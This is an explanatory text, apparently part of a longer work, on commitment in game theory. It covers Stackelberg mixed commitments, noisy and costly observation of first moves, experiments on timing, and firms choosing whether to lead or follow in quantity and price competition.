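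maximise Σ_s p_s u1(s, t)

subject to Σ_s p_s u2(s, t) ≥ Σ_s p_s u2(s, t′) for every other follower action t′,

with probabilities that are not negative and add up to 1. Both the objective and the constraints are linear in the probabilities, so this is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. The leader solves one program per follower action and chooses the mixture from the program with the highest value. If t is never a best response, its program has no solution and the leader can ignore it.

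The T/B game needs two programs:

- For L, maximise 1 + p subject to p ≥ 2(1 − p). The constraint requires p to be at least 2/3, and the solution is p = 1, with a value of 2.
- For R, maximise 3 + p subject to 2(1 − p) ≥ p. The constraint requires p to be at most 2/3, and the solution is p = 2/3, with a value of 11/3.

Agent 1 picks the solution for R. It doesn't need programs in which the follower randomises, because a follower that faces a known rule has an ordinary one-agent decision problem, in which at least one pure action is optimal.

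When a leader faces one follower whose payoffs it knows, the time needed to compute the leader's best mixture grows only polynomially with the size of the payoff table. Conitzer and Sandholm also prove that finding the best mixture becomes NP-hard when three agents commit one after another, or when the leader does not know which of several types of follower it faces. In either case, no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

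### What a leader can count on

Agent 1's gain in the T/B game illustrates a general result. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that in two-player games the leader's equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as its payoffs in the Nash and correlated equilibria of the simultaneous game. In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted mediator draws a pair of actions at random and privately tells each agent its own action, and neither agent can gain by disobeying.

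If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the earlier argument for equilibria in pure actions extends to every Nash equilibrium, because the leader can now commit to its part of the equilibrium even when that part is a mixture.

The argument for a correlated equilibrium needs one more step. Suppose the mediator tells the follower to play t. The follower can then work out how likely each of the leader's actions is, given that message, and t must be a best response to those probabilities or the follower would disobey. The leader could therefore commit to those probabilities, and the follower would reply with t. The leader's payoff in the correlated equilibrium is an average over the messages the follower might receive, so the leader's expected payoff after at least one message must equal or exceed that average. The leader can get at least the correlated equilibrium payoff by committing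 to the probabilities that go with that message.

In the battle of the sexes, for example, a mediator tosses a coin and sends both agents to the concert or both to the film, which gives agent 1 an average payoff of 1.5. Agent 1 gets 2 when the message is "concert", and it can secure that payoff without the mediator by committing to the concert.

"As a set" means that the comparison is between ranges of possible payoffs, which matters when the follower has ties. Suppose the follower gets 0 whatever happens, and the leader gets 1 if the follower plays L and 0 if it plays R. The follower is indifferent between L and R, so the leader's possible payoffs range from 0 to 1 with or without commitment. A leader that commits could end up with 0, although the simultaneous game also has an equilibrium in which it gets 1. For almost all payoffs this problem does not arise, and a leader that commits does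 at least as well as in its best simultaneous equilibrium.

The "convex strategy sets" in the title are sets where any mixture of two available commitments is also available. The leader's set is convex when it can commit to probabilities, but not when it can only show a single action. In matching pennies, a leader whose action is visible always loses 1. A leader that commits to a fair coin and hides the result gets 0, the same as in simultaneous play. The follower gains nothing from knowing that the coin is fair, since it would have expected that anyway.

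Von Stengel and Zamir find that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. One reason is that after the leader commits, the followers play a game among themselves that may have several equilibria. Suppose a singer commits to the probabilities of performing in the park or in the square. Two friends each choose one of these places and care only about meeting each other. The singer gets 0 if both friends are at the other place and 1 otherwise. If all three instead choose simultaneously, the friends may both go to the park or both to the square, and the singer joins them and gets 1. The friends may also each choose at random, which gives the singer 3/4.

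Now suppose the friends see the singer's odds and always meet wherever the singer is less likely to be. This is an equilibrium between the friends whatever the odds, because neither wants to go somewhere alone. The singer's best commitment is then even odds, which gives a payoff of 1/2. This is less than the singer gets in any equilibrium of simultaneous play. Adjusting the odds slightly does not help, because each friend strictly prefers to be where the other is.

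### Interventions that some agents see

Commitment is one of many interventions whose effect depends on who learns of them in time. Hammond and colleagues call an intervention "pre-policy" if the agents can adapt their rules to it and "post-policy" if they cannot. In a mechanised graph, a pre-policy intervention acts on one of the added nodes, so it can affect other agents' rules along the arrows. A post-policy intervention acts on an ordinary node and leaves all the rules unchanged.

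The hiring example illustrates the difference. Half of the workers are hard-working and half are lazy. A worker gains 5 from getting a job and loses utility by going to university, 1 if hard-working and 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses 1 from rejecting a hard-working one. Suppose a lottery now sends each worker to university with probability 1/2.

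If the firm learns of the lottery before it sets its hiring rule, it knows that a degree no longer indicates temperament. Hiring everyone gives it an average of 0.5, and rejecting everyone gives it −0.5, so it hires everyone. The average worker gets 5 minus half the average cost of university, or 4.25.

If the firm has already set its rule, the result depends on which equilibrium the agents were in. In one equilibrium, no worker goes to university, and the firm's rule is to hire workers without degrees and reject anyone with one. This rule doesn't lower the firm's payoff as long as there are no graduates. Once the lottery produces graduates, half of the workers pay for a degree that loses them the job, and the average worker's payoff is 1.75. Across all the equilibria, the worker's payoff under an unannounced lottery lies between 1.75 and 4.25.

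Hammond and colleagues stress that the two kinds of intervention differ in what the agents know when they decide, not in the order of events. The lottery could take place on the same day in both cases.

Their framework assumes that either every agent or no agent can respond to a given intervention. Mishra and colleagues drop this assumption. They break any intervention into four basic operations: changing how an ordinary node gets its value, changing how a rule or other added node gets its value, adding a node, and removing one. They then order the operations so that, for every agent, the game at some point in the sequence is exactly the one that agent sees. At each point in the sequence, the calculation finds an equilibrium of the current game, fixes the rules of the agents that will see no further changes, and then applies the next operations.

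In the T/B game, a visible commitment sets agent 1's rule to B before agent 2 chooses its rule, whereas a secret commitment does so after agent 2 has settled on L.

The sequence can also include an operation that reverses an earlier one, which makes it possible to describe deception. Mishra and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma in which Alice and Bob each get one year in jail if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one cooperates, that prisoner gets five years and the other goes free. Someone tells Alice that mutual cooperation will now set both of them free, then withdraws the offer before Bob chooses. In the game that Alice sees, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. If she is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and Bob defects, their combined sentence averages 4.5 years. Without the false promise, both would have defected, for a combined sentence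 of 4 years.

Alice reasons here as though Bob had heard the same promise. The sequence can represent an agent that misses a change, but that agent never suspects that others may have seen something different.

### A rule node or a decision with rules as its actions

Ordinary nodes alone can also represent rule observation. Agent 1 has a decision node C1 whose possible values are whole rules, so choosing a value sets p. A chance node A1 then comes out as T with probability p and as B otherwise. Arrows run from C1 to A1 and D2, and from A1 and D2 to the utility nodes. No arrow runs from A1 to D2, so agent 2 sees the probability but not the action. The result is a standard leader–follower diagram. In its subgame-perfect equilibrium, agent 1 chooses p = 2/3 and agent 2 replies with R.

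Conitzer discusses the equivalent construction for game trees in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*. He accepts that an optimal mixed commitment is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of this larger game, but argues that it still deserves study as a solution of the original one. One obvious reason is the size of the larger game. Agent 1 can choose any p from 0 to 1, so C1 has infinitely many values, while Hammond and colleagues' definitions for causal games assume finitely many by default. If we allow only whole percentages, C1 has 101 values, and agent 2 has 2¹⁰¹ pure rules because it must specify a reply to each value. The original game has only two actions per agent, and two small linear programs solve it.

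The larger diagram also brings back agent 2's threat to play L whatever agent 1 does, and subgame perfection is again needed to rule it out. In the mechanised graph, the threat never arises because agent 2 must best-respond to whichever rule the intervention sets.

The mechanised graph has no node for agent 1's choice of commitment. The intervention comes from outside the game, and finding the best one requires comparing the results of different interventions. The diagram with C1 includes that choice among the agent's decisions, so it is the better representation if committing itself lowers agent 1's utility, if agent 1 knows something relevant when it commits, or if it might prefer not to commit. The mechanised graph is more convenient for comparing committed and uncommitted play, because the underlying game stays the same and only the arrows into one rule node change.

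### When the source of an action makes no difference

A follower might also respond to how the leader arrived at its action. *Sequential Causal Normal Form Games* (2025), a paper for the AAAI 2026 artificial intelligence conference, tests a model in which the leader chooses both an action and the causal process that produces it, such as acting on instinct or overriding instinct with a deliberate choice. The paper compares the agents' total payoff in this model with their total payoff in ordinary Stackelberg equilibrium, using 50 randomly generated games and 50 constructed ones.

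The totals were identical in all 100. Leaders chose to act on instinct in 96% of cases, but deliberate choice would have led them to the same actions. It also made no difference whether followers could see which process the leader had used. According to the paper, this is because a follower that sees the action responds only to the action, whichever process produced it.

This agrees with the T/B game with an edge from D1 to D2, where agent 2 needs to know what agent 1 did but not the rule behind it. The explanation holds only if the follower sees the action and the action reveals nothing else the follower cares about. A follower that sees only the odds of a coin toss needs to know the leader's rule, and so does a card player who must judge what an opponent's bet reveals. The result is not evidence against the value of commitment, because the Stackelberg equilibrium used for comparison already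 includes commitment.

### Predictors that respond to a rule

Rule nodes are also used in decision theory, for problems in which someone predicts what an agent will do. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) applies them to Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

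In the mechanised graph, the prediction depends on the agent's decision rule and not on its decision. The predictor is much like a follower with rule observation, except that it has no payoff of its own and the problem specifies its response. Causal decision theory considers an intervention on the decision, which leaves the contents of the boxes unchanged, so it recommends taking both for an extra $1,000. Functional decision theory considers an intervention on the rule, which also changes the prediction, so it recommends the rule of taking only the opaque box, which then pays far more.

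The link with commitment is clearest when both boxes are transparent. Agents that follow causal decision theory take both boxes even when they see the million, because doing so gains them $1,000. The predictor foresees this and usually leaves the second box empty, so these agents expect about $11,000. If they could bind themselves in advance to take only the second box whenever it is full, they would expect $990,010. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent can get the same result without any means of binding itself, by acting as it would have wanted to commit to acting. In the graph, such an agent chooses its rule instead of its action, and evaluates the rule ignoring what it has since observed. Decision theorists call this property updatelessness.

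The rule node also prevents a contradiction. With transparent boxes, the decision depends on the prediction. If the prediction also depended on the decision, the graph would contain a loop. An agent that took only the second box when it was empty, and both boxes when it was full, would then make every prediction wrong. A prediction of what the agent would do on seeing a full box depends only on the agent's rule, so it creates no loop.

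Choosing a rule is not always enough to produce cooperation. In another of their examples, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with identical source code. If changing the agent's rule means physically changing the agent's own copy of the code, the change does not affect the twin's rule, and an updateless causal decision theorist still defects. The agent cooperates only if it treats its rule as a logical fact about the shared code, so that changing the rule for one would change it for both. MacDermott and colleagues note that no formal theory yet explains how to find out, by observation or experiment, what such a logical change would do.

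## When the follower sees the first move badly or not at all

In the T/B game, agent 1 gets 2 in simultaneous play and 3 if agent 2 sees its action first. The second figure assumes that agent 2 sees the action perfectly. If agent 2 can misread it, the diagram needs a chance node S for the signal that agent 2 receives, and a path replaces the direct edge:

D1 → S → D2

The signal is either t or b. It usually matches agent 1's action but is wrong with probability ε, the error rate. Agent 2 sees the signal but not the action. The payoffs still depend only on the two actions.

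Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even slight noise in the follower's observation of the first move eliminates the first-mover advantage. With an error rate of 1%, agent 1 would lose all of its advantage rather than about 1% of it.

### Why a little noise can undo a commitment

There is no equilibrium in which agent 1 plays B for certain. If agent 1 always played B, agent 2 would treat the signal t as an error, since signals are sometimes wrong, and would play R after either signal. Agent 1 could then switch to T and get 4 instead of 3.

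If agent 1 plays T for certain, agent 2 ignores the signal in the same way and always plays L. Agent 1 has no reason to switch to B, which would give it only 1. The only equilibrium in pure rules is therefore (T, L), as in simultaneous play, and agent 1 gets 2. The same argument holds for an error rate of one in a million.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, restate the general result that the noisy game has exactly the same pure equilibria as the simultaneous game, provided the follower has a single best reply to each of the leader's actions.

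Subgame perfection cannot restore the commitment. Agent 2 now needs agent 1's decision rule to judge whether the signal is likely to be right, so the two decisions rely on each other and the only subgame is the whole game.

### The equilibrium that stays close to commitment

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's claim depends on leaving out mixed equilibria. If agent 1 sometimes plays T, agent 2 can no longer dismiss the signal t as an error.

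Agent 2's expected payoff is the probability of T if it plays L and twice the probability of B if it plays R, so it is indifferent when T is twice as likely as B. With an error rate of 1%, the signal t multiplies the odds of T against B by 0.99/0.01 = 99. Agent 2 is therefore indifferent after t if the prior odds were 2 to 99, which means agent 1 plays T with probability 2/101, or about 2%. After b, agent 2 is almost certain of B and plays R.

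Agent 1 must also be indifferent, or it would not mix. T earns it 1 more than B in either column, and R earns it 2 more than L in either row. Playing B instead of T must therefore raise the probability of R by exactly 1/2. If agent 2 plays R with probability r after t, the rise is 0.98(1 − r), which gives r ≈ 0.49. Agent 1's expected payoff is then

1 + 2(0.99 + 0.01 × 0.49) ≈ 2.99

In a third equilibrium, close to (T, L), agent 1 nearly always plays T, and agent 2 is indifferent after b instead of after t.

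| Probability that agent 1 plays T | Agent 2 plays R after t | Agent 2 plays R after b | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | never | never | 2 | 1 |
| 99.5% | never | 51% | 2.01 | 0.995 |
| 2% | 49% | always | 2.99 | 1.96 |

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, used the game-solving software Gambit to compute the equilibria of Bagwell's own example, where each of the leader's payoffs is 2 higher than agent 1's. With a signal that is 99% accurate, he also found three equilibria. The one with a high probability of commitment exists as long as the signal is right at least 75% of the time.

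As the error rate falls to zero, the outcome in the third row of the table approaches (B, R), but Agent 2's rule does not approach the subgame-perfect one, because Agent 2 still plays R about half the time after t. Van Damme and Hurkens also developed a theory of how players choose among equilibria, which selects the equilibrium near the commitment outcome. For games with several leaders and followers, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) prove in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that, for almost all payoffs, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the noiseless game is approximated by an equilibrium outcome of the game with small noise.

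The graph is the same for every positive error rate, so it cannot be used to settle any of this. In the T/B game, agent 1's payoff in the equilibrium near commitment is 2.99 at an error rate of 1%, 2.88 at 10% and 2.5 at 25%. Between 25% and 75%, (T, L) is the only equilibrium, and at 50% the signal carries no information. In a mechanised graph, the error rate belongs to the node Θ_S, which has arrows into both agents' rule nodes. These arrows show that both agents respond to the error rate, but not how much it matters.

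### Missing a move and misreading it

The kind of error can matter more than its frequency. Suppose agent 2's signal is agent 1's true action with probability q and blank otherwise, so agent 2 sometimes sees nothing but never misreads the action.

If agent 2 plays R after a blank, agent 1 gets 3 from B and 2q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 2q from T, so B is optimal whenever q is at least 1/2. Agent 1 can therefore get the full payoff of 3 in a pure equilibrium even if agent 2 misses four moves in ten, as long as agent 2 knows when it has missed one. If agent 2 instead misreads one move in a hundred, agent 1 gets 2 in the only pure equilibrium. The results differ because, when moves can be missed but not misread, a blank gives agent 2 no information about the action and a signal of t proves that agent 1 played T.

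Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, analyse such a game with different payoffs. In a pure equilibrium, the leader commits if the follower sees its action at least 3/4 of the time, and gives up the commitment if the follower sees it at most 2/3 of the time. No pure equilibrium exists between these values.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer mainly object that Bagwell's result requires the follower to be so sure of the leader's action that no evidence could change its mind. They consider this unrealistic because people are rarely so sure of another person's rationality, preferences or beliefs. Any doubt gives the follower a reason to look, so the leader may still gain from commitment.

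The amount of doubt needed in the T/B game is small. Suppose agent 1 plays the opposite of what it intends 2% of the time, and agent 2 misreads the action 1% of the time. If agent 1 intends B, then after the signal t, T is slightly more than twice as likely as B, so agent 2 plays L. If agent 1 intends T, then after the signal b, B is about twice as likely as T, so agent 2 plays R. Agent 2 therefore follows the signal whatever agent 1 intends. Agent 1 expects a payoff of about 2.96 if it intends B and 2.04 if it intends T, so the equilibrium at (T, L) disappears. The leader's slips can thus restore the first-mover advantage that the observer's errors removed, if slips are about twice as common as those errors.

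### An experiment with envelopes

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction in Berlin in 1998. The leader's payoffs, in German marks, were exactly 1.6 times those of agent 1 in the T/B game. The follower's payoffs were different, but as in the T/B game, the follower did best by matching its reply to the leader's action.

In the noisy treatments, each leader wrote a choice on a sticker and stuck it inside an envelope. The leader then drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower read the outside, chose a reply, and only then opened the envelope. No one met the same partner twice. Forty economics students played in each of three treatments, half of them as leaders, and another 22 people played a longer version.

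| Error rate | Rounds | Leaders who committed in the first round | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's pure equilibrium fits only the early rounds with 10% noise. In all three noisy sessions, leaders committed more often as they gained experience. By the end, they committed less often without noise than with 1% noise. Huck and Müller attribute this mainly to boredom, since the noiseless game was so simple that some players tried other moves for a change.

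Leaders learned to commit because followers mostly believed the report in the envelope. When it showed the commitment, followers gave the reply Bagwell predicts in less than 8% of cases. In the units of the T/B game, a leader whose followers trust the signal expects 2.98 from committing and 2.02 from not committing at 1% noise. At 10% noise, the figures are 2.8 and 2.2. Followers also lose little by trusting the signal. At 1% noise, a follower whose leaders always commit would lose less than two pfennigs a round by believing the occasional false report.

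The evidence against the pure equilibrium is stronger than the evidence for the mixed one. Leaders' choices in the last round were compatible with van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium, but that equilibrium also requires followers to disregard many signals that the leader did not commit. Followers should have disregarded 49% of these signals at 1% noise and 37.5% at 10%, but across all the noisy rounds they disregarded only 14 of 102. Huck and Müller could not reject the equilibrium on this point because they tested only the last rounds, which had few such signals. A simpler account is that followers took the signals at face value and leaders noticed.

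### When looking costs something

Agent 2 may also be able to see agent 1's action perfectly, but lose some utility by looking. The diagram then needs another decision node for agent 2, whether to look, with arrows into the signal and into agent 2's utility. If agent 2 looks, the signal equals agent 1's action, and otherwise it is blank.

When looking has a cost, agent 2 never looks in a pure equilibrium because it already knows what agent 1 will do, so agent 1 has no reason to honour its commitment. Várdy showed in 2004 that this destroys the value of commitment in pure equilibria of games with finitely many actions, but that mixed equilibria restore it if the cost of looking is small enough (recounted in Morgan and Várdy, 2005, *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*).

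Suppose that looking at agent 1's move in the T/B game lowers agent 2's payoff by 0.01. In the mixed equilibrium near commitment, agent 1 plays T 1% of the time. When agent 2 looks and sees T, it gains 1 by playing L instead of R, so the expected gain from looking is 0.01, which exactly offsets the loss. Agent 2 looks half the time and plays R when it does not look. Agent 1 then expects 3 from either action, the same as from a perfectly visible commitment. The equilibrium at (T, L), where agent 2 never looks, still exists.

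Morgan and Várdy prove that this remedy does not work in a contest where two rivals spend effort to win a prize and the follower can pay to see the leader's effort. Suppose each rival's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, and the prize is worth 120 to the leader and 80 to the follower.

| | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader expects | Follower expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
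| Simultaneous play | 28.8 | 19.2 | 43.2 | 12.8 |
| Free observation | 45 | 15 | 45 | 5 |

With any positive cost of looking, the only equilibrium outcome is the one in the first row. Looking is worthwhile only if the leader randomises. But whatever the probability that the follower looks, the leader's expected payoff peaks at a single level of effort, so the leader always chooses that level, which the follower can work out without looking. In this example, the follower is also better off if looking costs enough to be pointless.

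In what Morgan and Várdy call a tournament, the follower can pay to see the result of the leader's effort instead of the effort itself, as when a long jumper learns how far a rival has jumped. The result also depends on luck, which the follower cannot predict, so a small price is worth paying and the leader keeps the full value of commitment. The graph shows how this differs from a contest, since the signal's arrow comes from the leader's decision in a contest and from a chance node between that decision and the payoffs in a tournament.

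In *The Fragility of Commitment*, Morgan and Vardy (2013) extend the negative result to many standard games, including models of firms that choose quantities or prices. They also find that commitment regains its value if players are boundedly rational, as in quantal-response equilibrium, where players choose better actions more often but still make mistakes. This fits the effect of slips in the T/B game.

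A follower that does worse by seeing the first move might prefer not to see it. In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) let players in a bargaining experiment commit to not seeing the other side's demand. Players learned to use this option, but only after substantial time.

### Seeing only part of the move

A follower may also see some features of the leader's action and miss others. For example, an attacker watching a security force might see only some of what it does. Neither the Stackelberg solution nor simultaneous play quite fits such games, and *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) introduced equilibrium concepts for them.

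Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, show that a leader whose action is only partly observed can do worse than in simultaneous play, although one might expect it to end up between simultaneous play and full commitment. They divide the leader's possible actions into groups, and the follower learns, without error, only which group the action belongs to. They prove that, under a mild restriction on the follower's beliefs, this gives the same outcomes as letting the leader commit publicly to a group and choose within it later.

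In one example, two firms choose quantities, x for the leader and y for the follower. The leader's profit is x − xy − 0.6x², and the follower's is y − xy − 0.6y². If they choose simultaneously, each produces 5/11 and the leader earns about 0.124. If the follower sees the leader's exact quantity before choosing, the leader produces 1, the follower produces nothing, and the leader earns 0.4.

Suppose the follower learns only whether the leader's quantity lies in a band above 1/8 and up to 1/3. If it lies outside the band, the follower may believe that the leader produced exactly 1/8, and so produce about 0.73 itself. This belief is consistent because the leader's best reply to that output is about 0.23, which is inside the band, and its best choice outside the band is 1/8. The leader therefore earns at most about 0.024 outside the band. It does better to stay inside and produce 1/3, which earns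 it 0.081, about a third less than in simultaneous play.

The leader would like to show that it produced 5/11, but the signal cannot distinguish 5/11 from 1/8. The result also depends on the follower's pessimism, because the same game has another equilibrium in which the follower believes that an output outside the band is 5/11 and the leader earns 0.124. According to Bizzotto and colleagues, a leader always does at least as well as in its worst simultaneous equilibrium if the groups are unbroken intervals that do not overlap. Coarse observation can even help the leader. If the follower can tell only whether the leader's quantity is at least 3/2, the leader produces 3/2 and earns 0.15.

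The graph for coarse observation is also D1 → S → D2, so the same graph can represent a signal that preserves the first mover's advantage, removes it, or makes moving first a handicap. A diagram with a signal node therefore needs to state the signal's distribution as well.

### When the follower sees nothing

If the signal carries no information, we can remove the arrow into D2. The diagram then represents an unseen earlier move the same way as a simultaneous one, as with the sealed bids. Experiments suggest that people don't always treat the two the same way.

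*Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (Capra, Holt and Lin, 2025) summarises an experiment by Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1993) in which people played the battle of the sexes. When both players moved simultaneously, play converged to the mixed equilibrium, in which they often fail to coordinate. When one player moved first and the other knew this but could not see the choice, play settled on the equilibrium the first mover preferred. Knowing the order of moves was enough to produce much the same result as an observation edge.

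Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004) turned this into a rule for choosing among equilibria, called virtual observability. They find the subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game in which the second mover can see the first move. If its outcome is also an equilibrium of the real game, they predict that outcome. Otherwise, they predict that timing has no effect. In the battle of the sexes, the rule selects the first mover's preferred equilibrium. In the T/B game, it predicts that timing has no effect, because (B, R) is not an equilibrium when agent 2 cannot see the first move.

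Their experiments supported the idea in "weak link" games, where players again have several equilibria to coordinate on. The effect was much weaker in ultimatum bargaining, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject it. Proposers made nearly identical offers whether they moved first, second or simultaneously, and timing had only a small effect on responders. Weber and colleagues suspected that concerns about fairness outweighed the effect of order.

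Capra and colleagues looked for timing effects in games with a single equilibrium, where Weber's rule predicts none. They also tested a stronger theory, in which the first mover actually acts as though the second mover could see the first move, and the second mover anticipates this. In the T/B game, that theory predicts (B, R) even without an edge.

One of their games was the Traveler's Dilemma. Two travellers each claim between $4 and $8, in steps of 50 cents, for identical damaged antiques. If the claims differ, both receive the lower one, plus $1 for the traveller who made it and minus $1 for the other. If the claims are equal, both receive that amount. Each traveller gains by undercutting the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim $4. The bolder theory predicts that the first mover will claim $8, expecting the second to undercut any claim by 50 cents, and that the second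 will claim $7.50.

The 108 participants played this game both simultaneously and in sequence, once each, and learned nothing about the results in between.

| | Average claim | Share claiming $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | $5.94 | 26% |
| First movers | $5.57 | 37% |
| Second movers | $6.14 | 15% |

Timing affected claims, but in the opposite direction to the bolder theory's prediction. First movers claimed less than second movers and chose the equilibrium claim more than twice as often. Capra and colleagues suggest that going first makes people think harder about strategy. The evidence is modest, with 54 people in each role and a p-value of 0.039 for the difference in claims. First movers claimed 27 cents less on average than they did in simultaneous play, while second movers claimed about the same.

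The other game was a modified trust game. An investor with $4 decides how much to pass to a trustee, who receives three times that amount and decides how much to send back. Neither sees the other's choice, and if the trustee sends back less than twice the investment, both end up with $2. The only equilibrium is for both to send nothing. The bolder theory predicts that the investor will pass all $4 if the investor moves first, and that both will send nothing if the trustee moves first.

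Investors passed an average of $1.94 when they moved first and $1.98 when they moved second. Trustees sent back $5.52 when the investor moved first and $5.37 when they moved first themselves. Neither difference was significant. The sample is too small to rule out an effect of a few tens of cents, but it easily rules out the $4 effect the theory predicts. Poulsen and Roos likewise found only weak effects of physical timing in their bargaining game.

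The missing edge is still a correct way to represent that the follower does not observe the first move, but people may play two games with the same diagram differently. Where the diagram permits several equilibria, they may use the order of moves to pick one. The modeller can represent this without an observation edge by adding a chance node for who goes first, with arrows to both decisions. Both players going to the first mover's favourite is then an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

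Such a node does not explain how people play the Traveler's Dilemma, where $4 is the only equilibrium whoever goes first. First and second movers' claims differed by 57 cents, but both groups claimed over $1.50 more than the equilibrium. In this game, the assumption that players best-respond to each other causes more error than the missing edge.

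## Two firms that choose whether to move first or wait

In the games so far, the rules fix who moves first and what the other agent can see. Competing firms often have some say in this. A firm can commit to a production plan early or wait until it knows what its rival is doing. Whether it would rather go first or second depends on whether the firms compete by setting quantities or prices.

### Setting quantities

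Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost. If firm 1 produces x and firm 2 produces y, the price is 12 − x − y. Firm 1 then earns x(12 − x − y), and its best reply to y is (12 − y)/2. Without an observation edge, each firm's quantity must be a best reply to the other's, which is true only when both produce 4. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16. Economists call this outcome the Cournot equilibrium, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who analysed a market with two sellers of spring water in 1838.

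With an edge from firm 1's decision to firm 2's, firm 2 replies to x with (12 − x)/2. Firm 1 therefore earns

x(12 − x − (12 − x)/2) = x(12 − x)/2

which is highest at x = 6. Firm 2 then produces 3, the price is 3, and the firms earn 18 and 9. The value of commitment to the leader is 2, while the follower loses 7. Buyers get 9 units at a price of 3 instead of 8 units at a price of 4.

Once firm 2 has settled on 3, firm 1 would gain by going back on its commitment, since it could earn 20.25 by cutting its output to 4.5. Leading remains an advantage only if firm 1 cannot make that cut and firm 2 sees firm 1's quantity clearly enough, because noise can undo a commitment here as it does in the T/B game.

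### Setting prices

Now suppose the firms sell similar but not identical products, and each sets its own price. A firm that charges p while its rival charges r sells 12 − 2p + r units and earns p(12 − 2p + r), so its best reply to r is (12 + r)/4. When they choose prices simultaneously, each charges 4, sells 8 units and earns 32.

If firm 2 sees firm 1's price first, firm 1 earns

p(12 − 2p + (12 + p)/4) = p(15 − 1.75p)

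The best price for firm 1 is 30/7, or about 4.29, and firm 2 replies with about 4.07.

| | Each firm in simultaneous play | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 16 | 18 | 9 |
| Prices | 32 | 32.1 | 33.2 |

A price leader gains slightly from being seen, but its follower gains more. The two rows differ because the follower's best reply has a different slope in each. In simultaneous equilibrium, each firm's choice is already its best against the other's, so a small change by the leader affects its own profit mainly through the follower's reply. When firms set quantities, the follower cuts its output by half a unit for every extra unit the leader produces. The leader benefits from that cut, so it expands, which lowers the price for both. When firms set prices, the follower raises its price by 1/4 when the leader raises its own by 1. The leader benefits from that increase, so it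 charges more, and some of its customers go to the follower.

Van Damme and Hurkens (2004), in *Endogenous Price Leadership*, give a general argument for why the follower does better when the firms are identical. If the follower matched the leader's price, both would earn the same, about 33.1 in this example. The follower earns a little more by undercutting, which leaves the leader with less than 33.1. The leader still earns more than in simultaneous play, because it could have kept its price at 4 and earned 32.

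*Second-mover advantage and price leadership in Bertrand duopoly* (2006) shows that even when firms set prices, a firm with a sufficiently large cost advantage earns more by leading than by following. With the demand used here, a firm with no costs whose rival has a cost of 8 per unit earns about 51.6 as leader and 51.4 as follower.

As with the two-by-two games, the influence diagram for sequential play is the same whichever role pays better. *Compositionality and String Diagrams for Game Theory* (Hedges, Shprits and colleagues, 2016) uses a different graphical language, in which strings carry information between the parts of a game. It puts the quantity game's demand, cost and profit functions into a single box and uses that box for both simultaneous and sequential play, so only the timing of the decisions differs.

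### Two ways to choose the timing

If leading and following yield different profits, each firm will try to get the better role. *Endogenous timing in duopoly games* (Hamilton and Slutsky, 1988 working paper; journal article 1990) proposed two games in which firms choose when to move.

In the game with observable delay, each firm announces whether it will move early or late, without knowing the other's announcement. Both then learn the announcements and set their quantities or prices in that order. If they have announced the same period, they choose simultaneously. The profits calculated above give the payoffs from each pair of announcements. For quantity setters these are:

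| | Firm 2 early | Firm 2 late |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 early** | 16, 16 | 18, 9 |
| **Firm 1 late** | 9, 18 | 16, 16 |

Moving early is better whatever the rival does, since 16 is more than 9 and 18 is more than 16. Both firms therefore move early, play simultaneously and earn 16. For price setters the table is:

| | Firm 2 early | Firm 2 late |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 early** | 32, 32 | 32.1, 33.2 |
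| **Firm 1 late** | 33.2, 32.1 | 32, 32 |

Here each firm wants to do the opposite of its rival. The game has two equilibria in pure rules, one with each firm as leader, and the firms disagree about which is better. In a third equilibrium, each firm moves early only 11% of the time, because following is much more attractive than leading. Both firms therefore wait 79% of the time and end up choosing simultaneously.

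The result for quantity setters also holds in many other markets. *Stackelberg versus Cournot equilibrium* (1999) considers a wide range of demand and cost functions and finds that simultaneous play predominates, although sequential play is natural under some restrictive conditions.

In Hamilton and Slutsky's other game, called action commitment, a firm can move early only by committing to a particular quantity or price, without knowing whether its rival is also committing. A firm that waits learns what its rival did in the first period before choosing.

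When firms set quantities, this game has three subgame-perfect equilibria in pure rules. In two of them, one firm commits to 6 and the other waits and then produces 3. In the third, both commit to 4. Waiting is never worse than committing to 4 and sometimes better, because a firm that waits can make its best reply if its rival commits. If its rival waits, the firm earns 16 whether it commits to 4 or also waits. Hamilton and Slutsky set aside equilibria that rely on such weakly dominated choices, which leaves only the two in which one firm leads.

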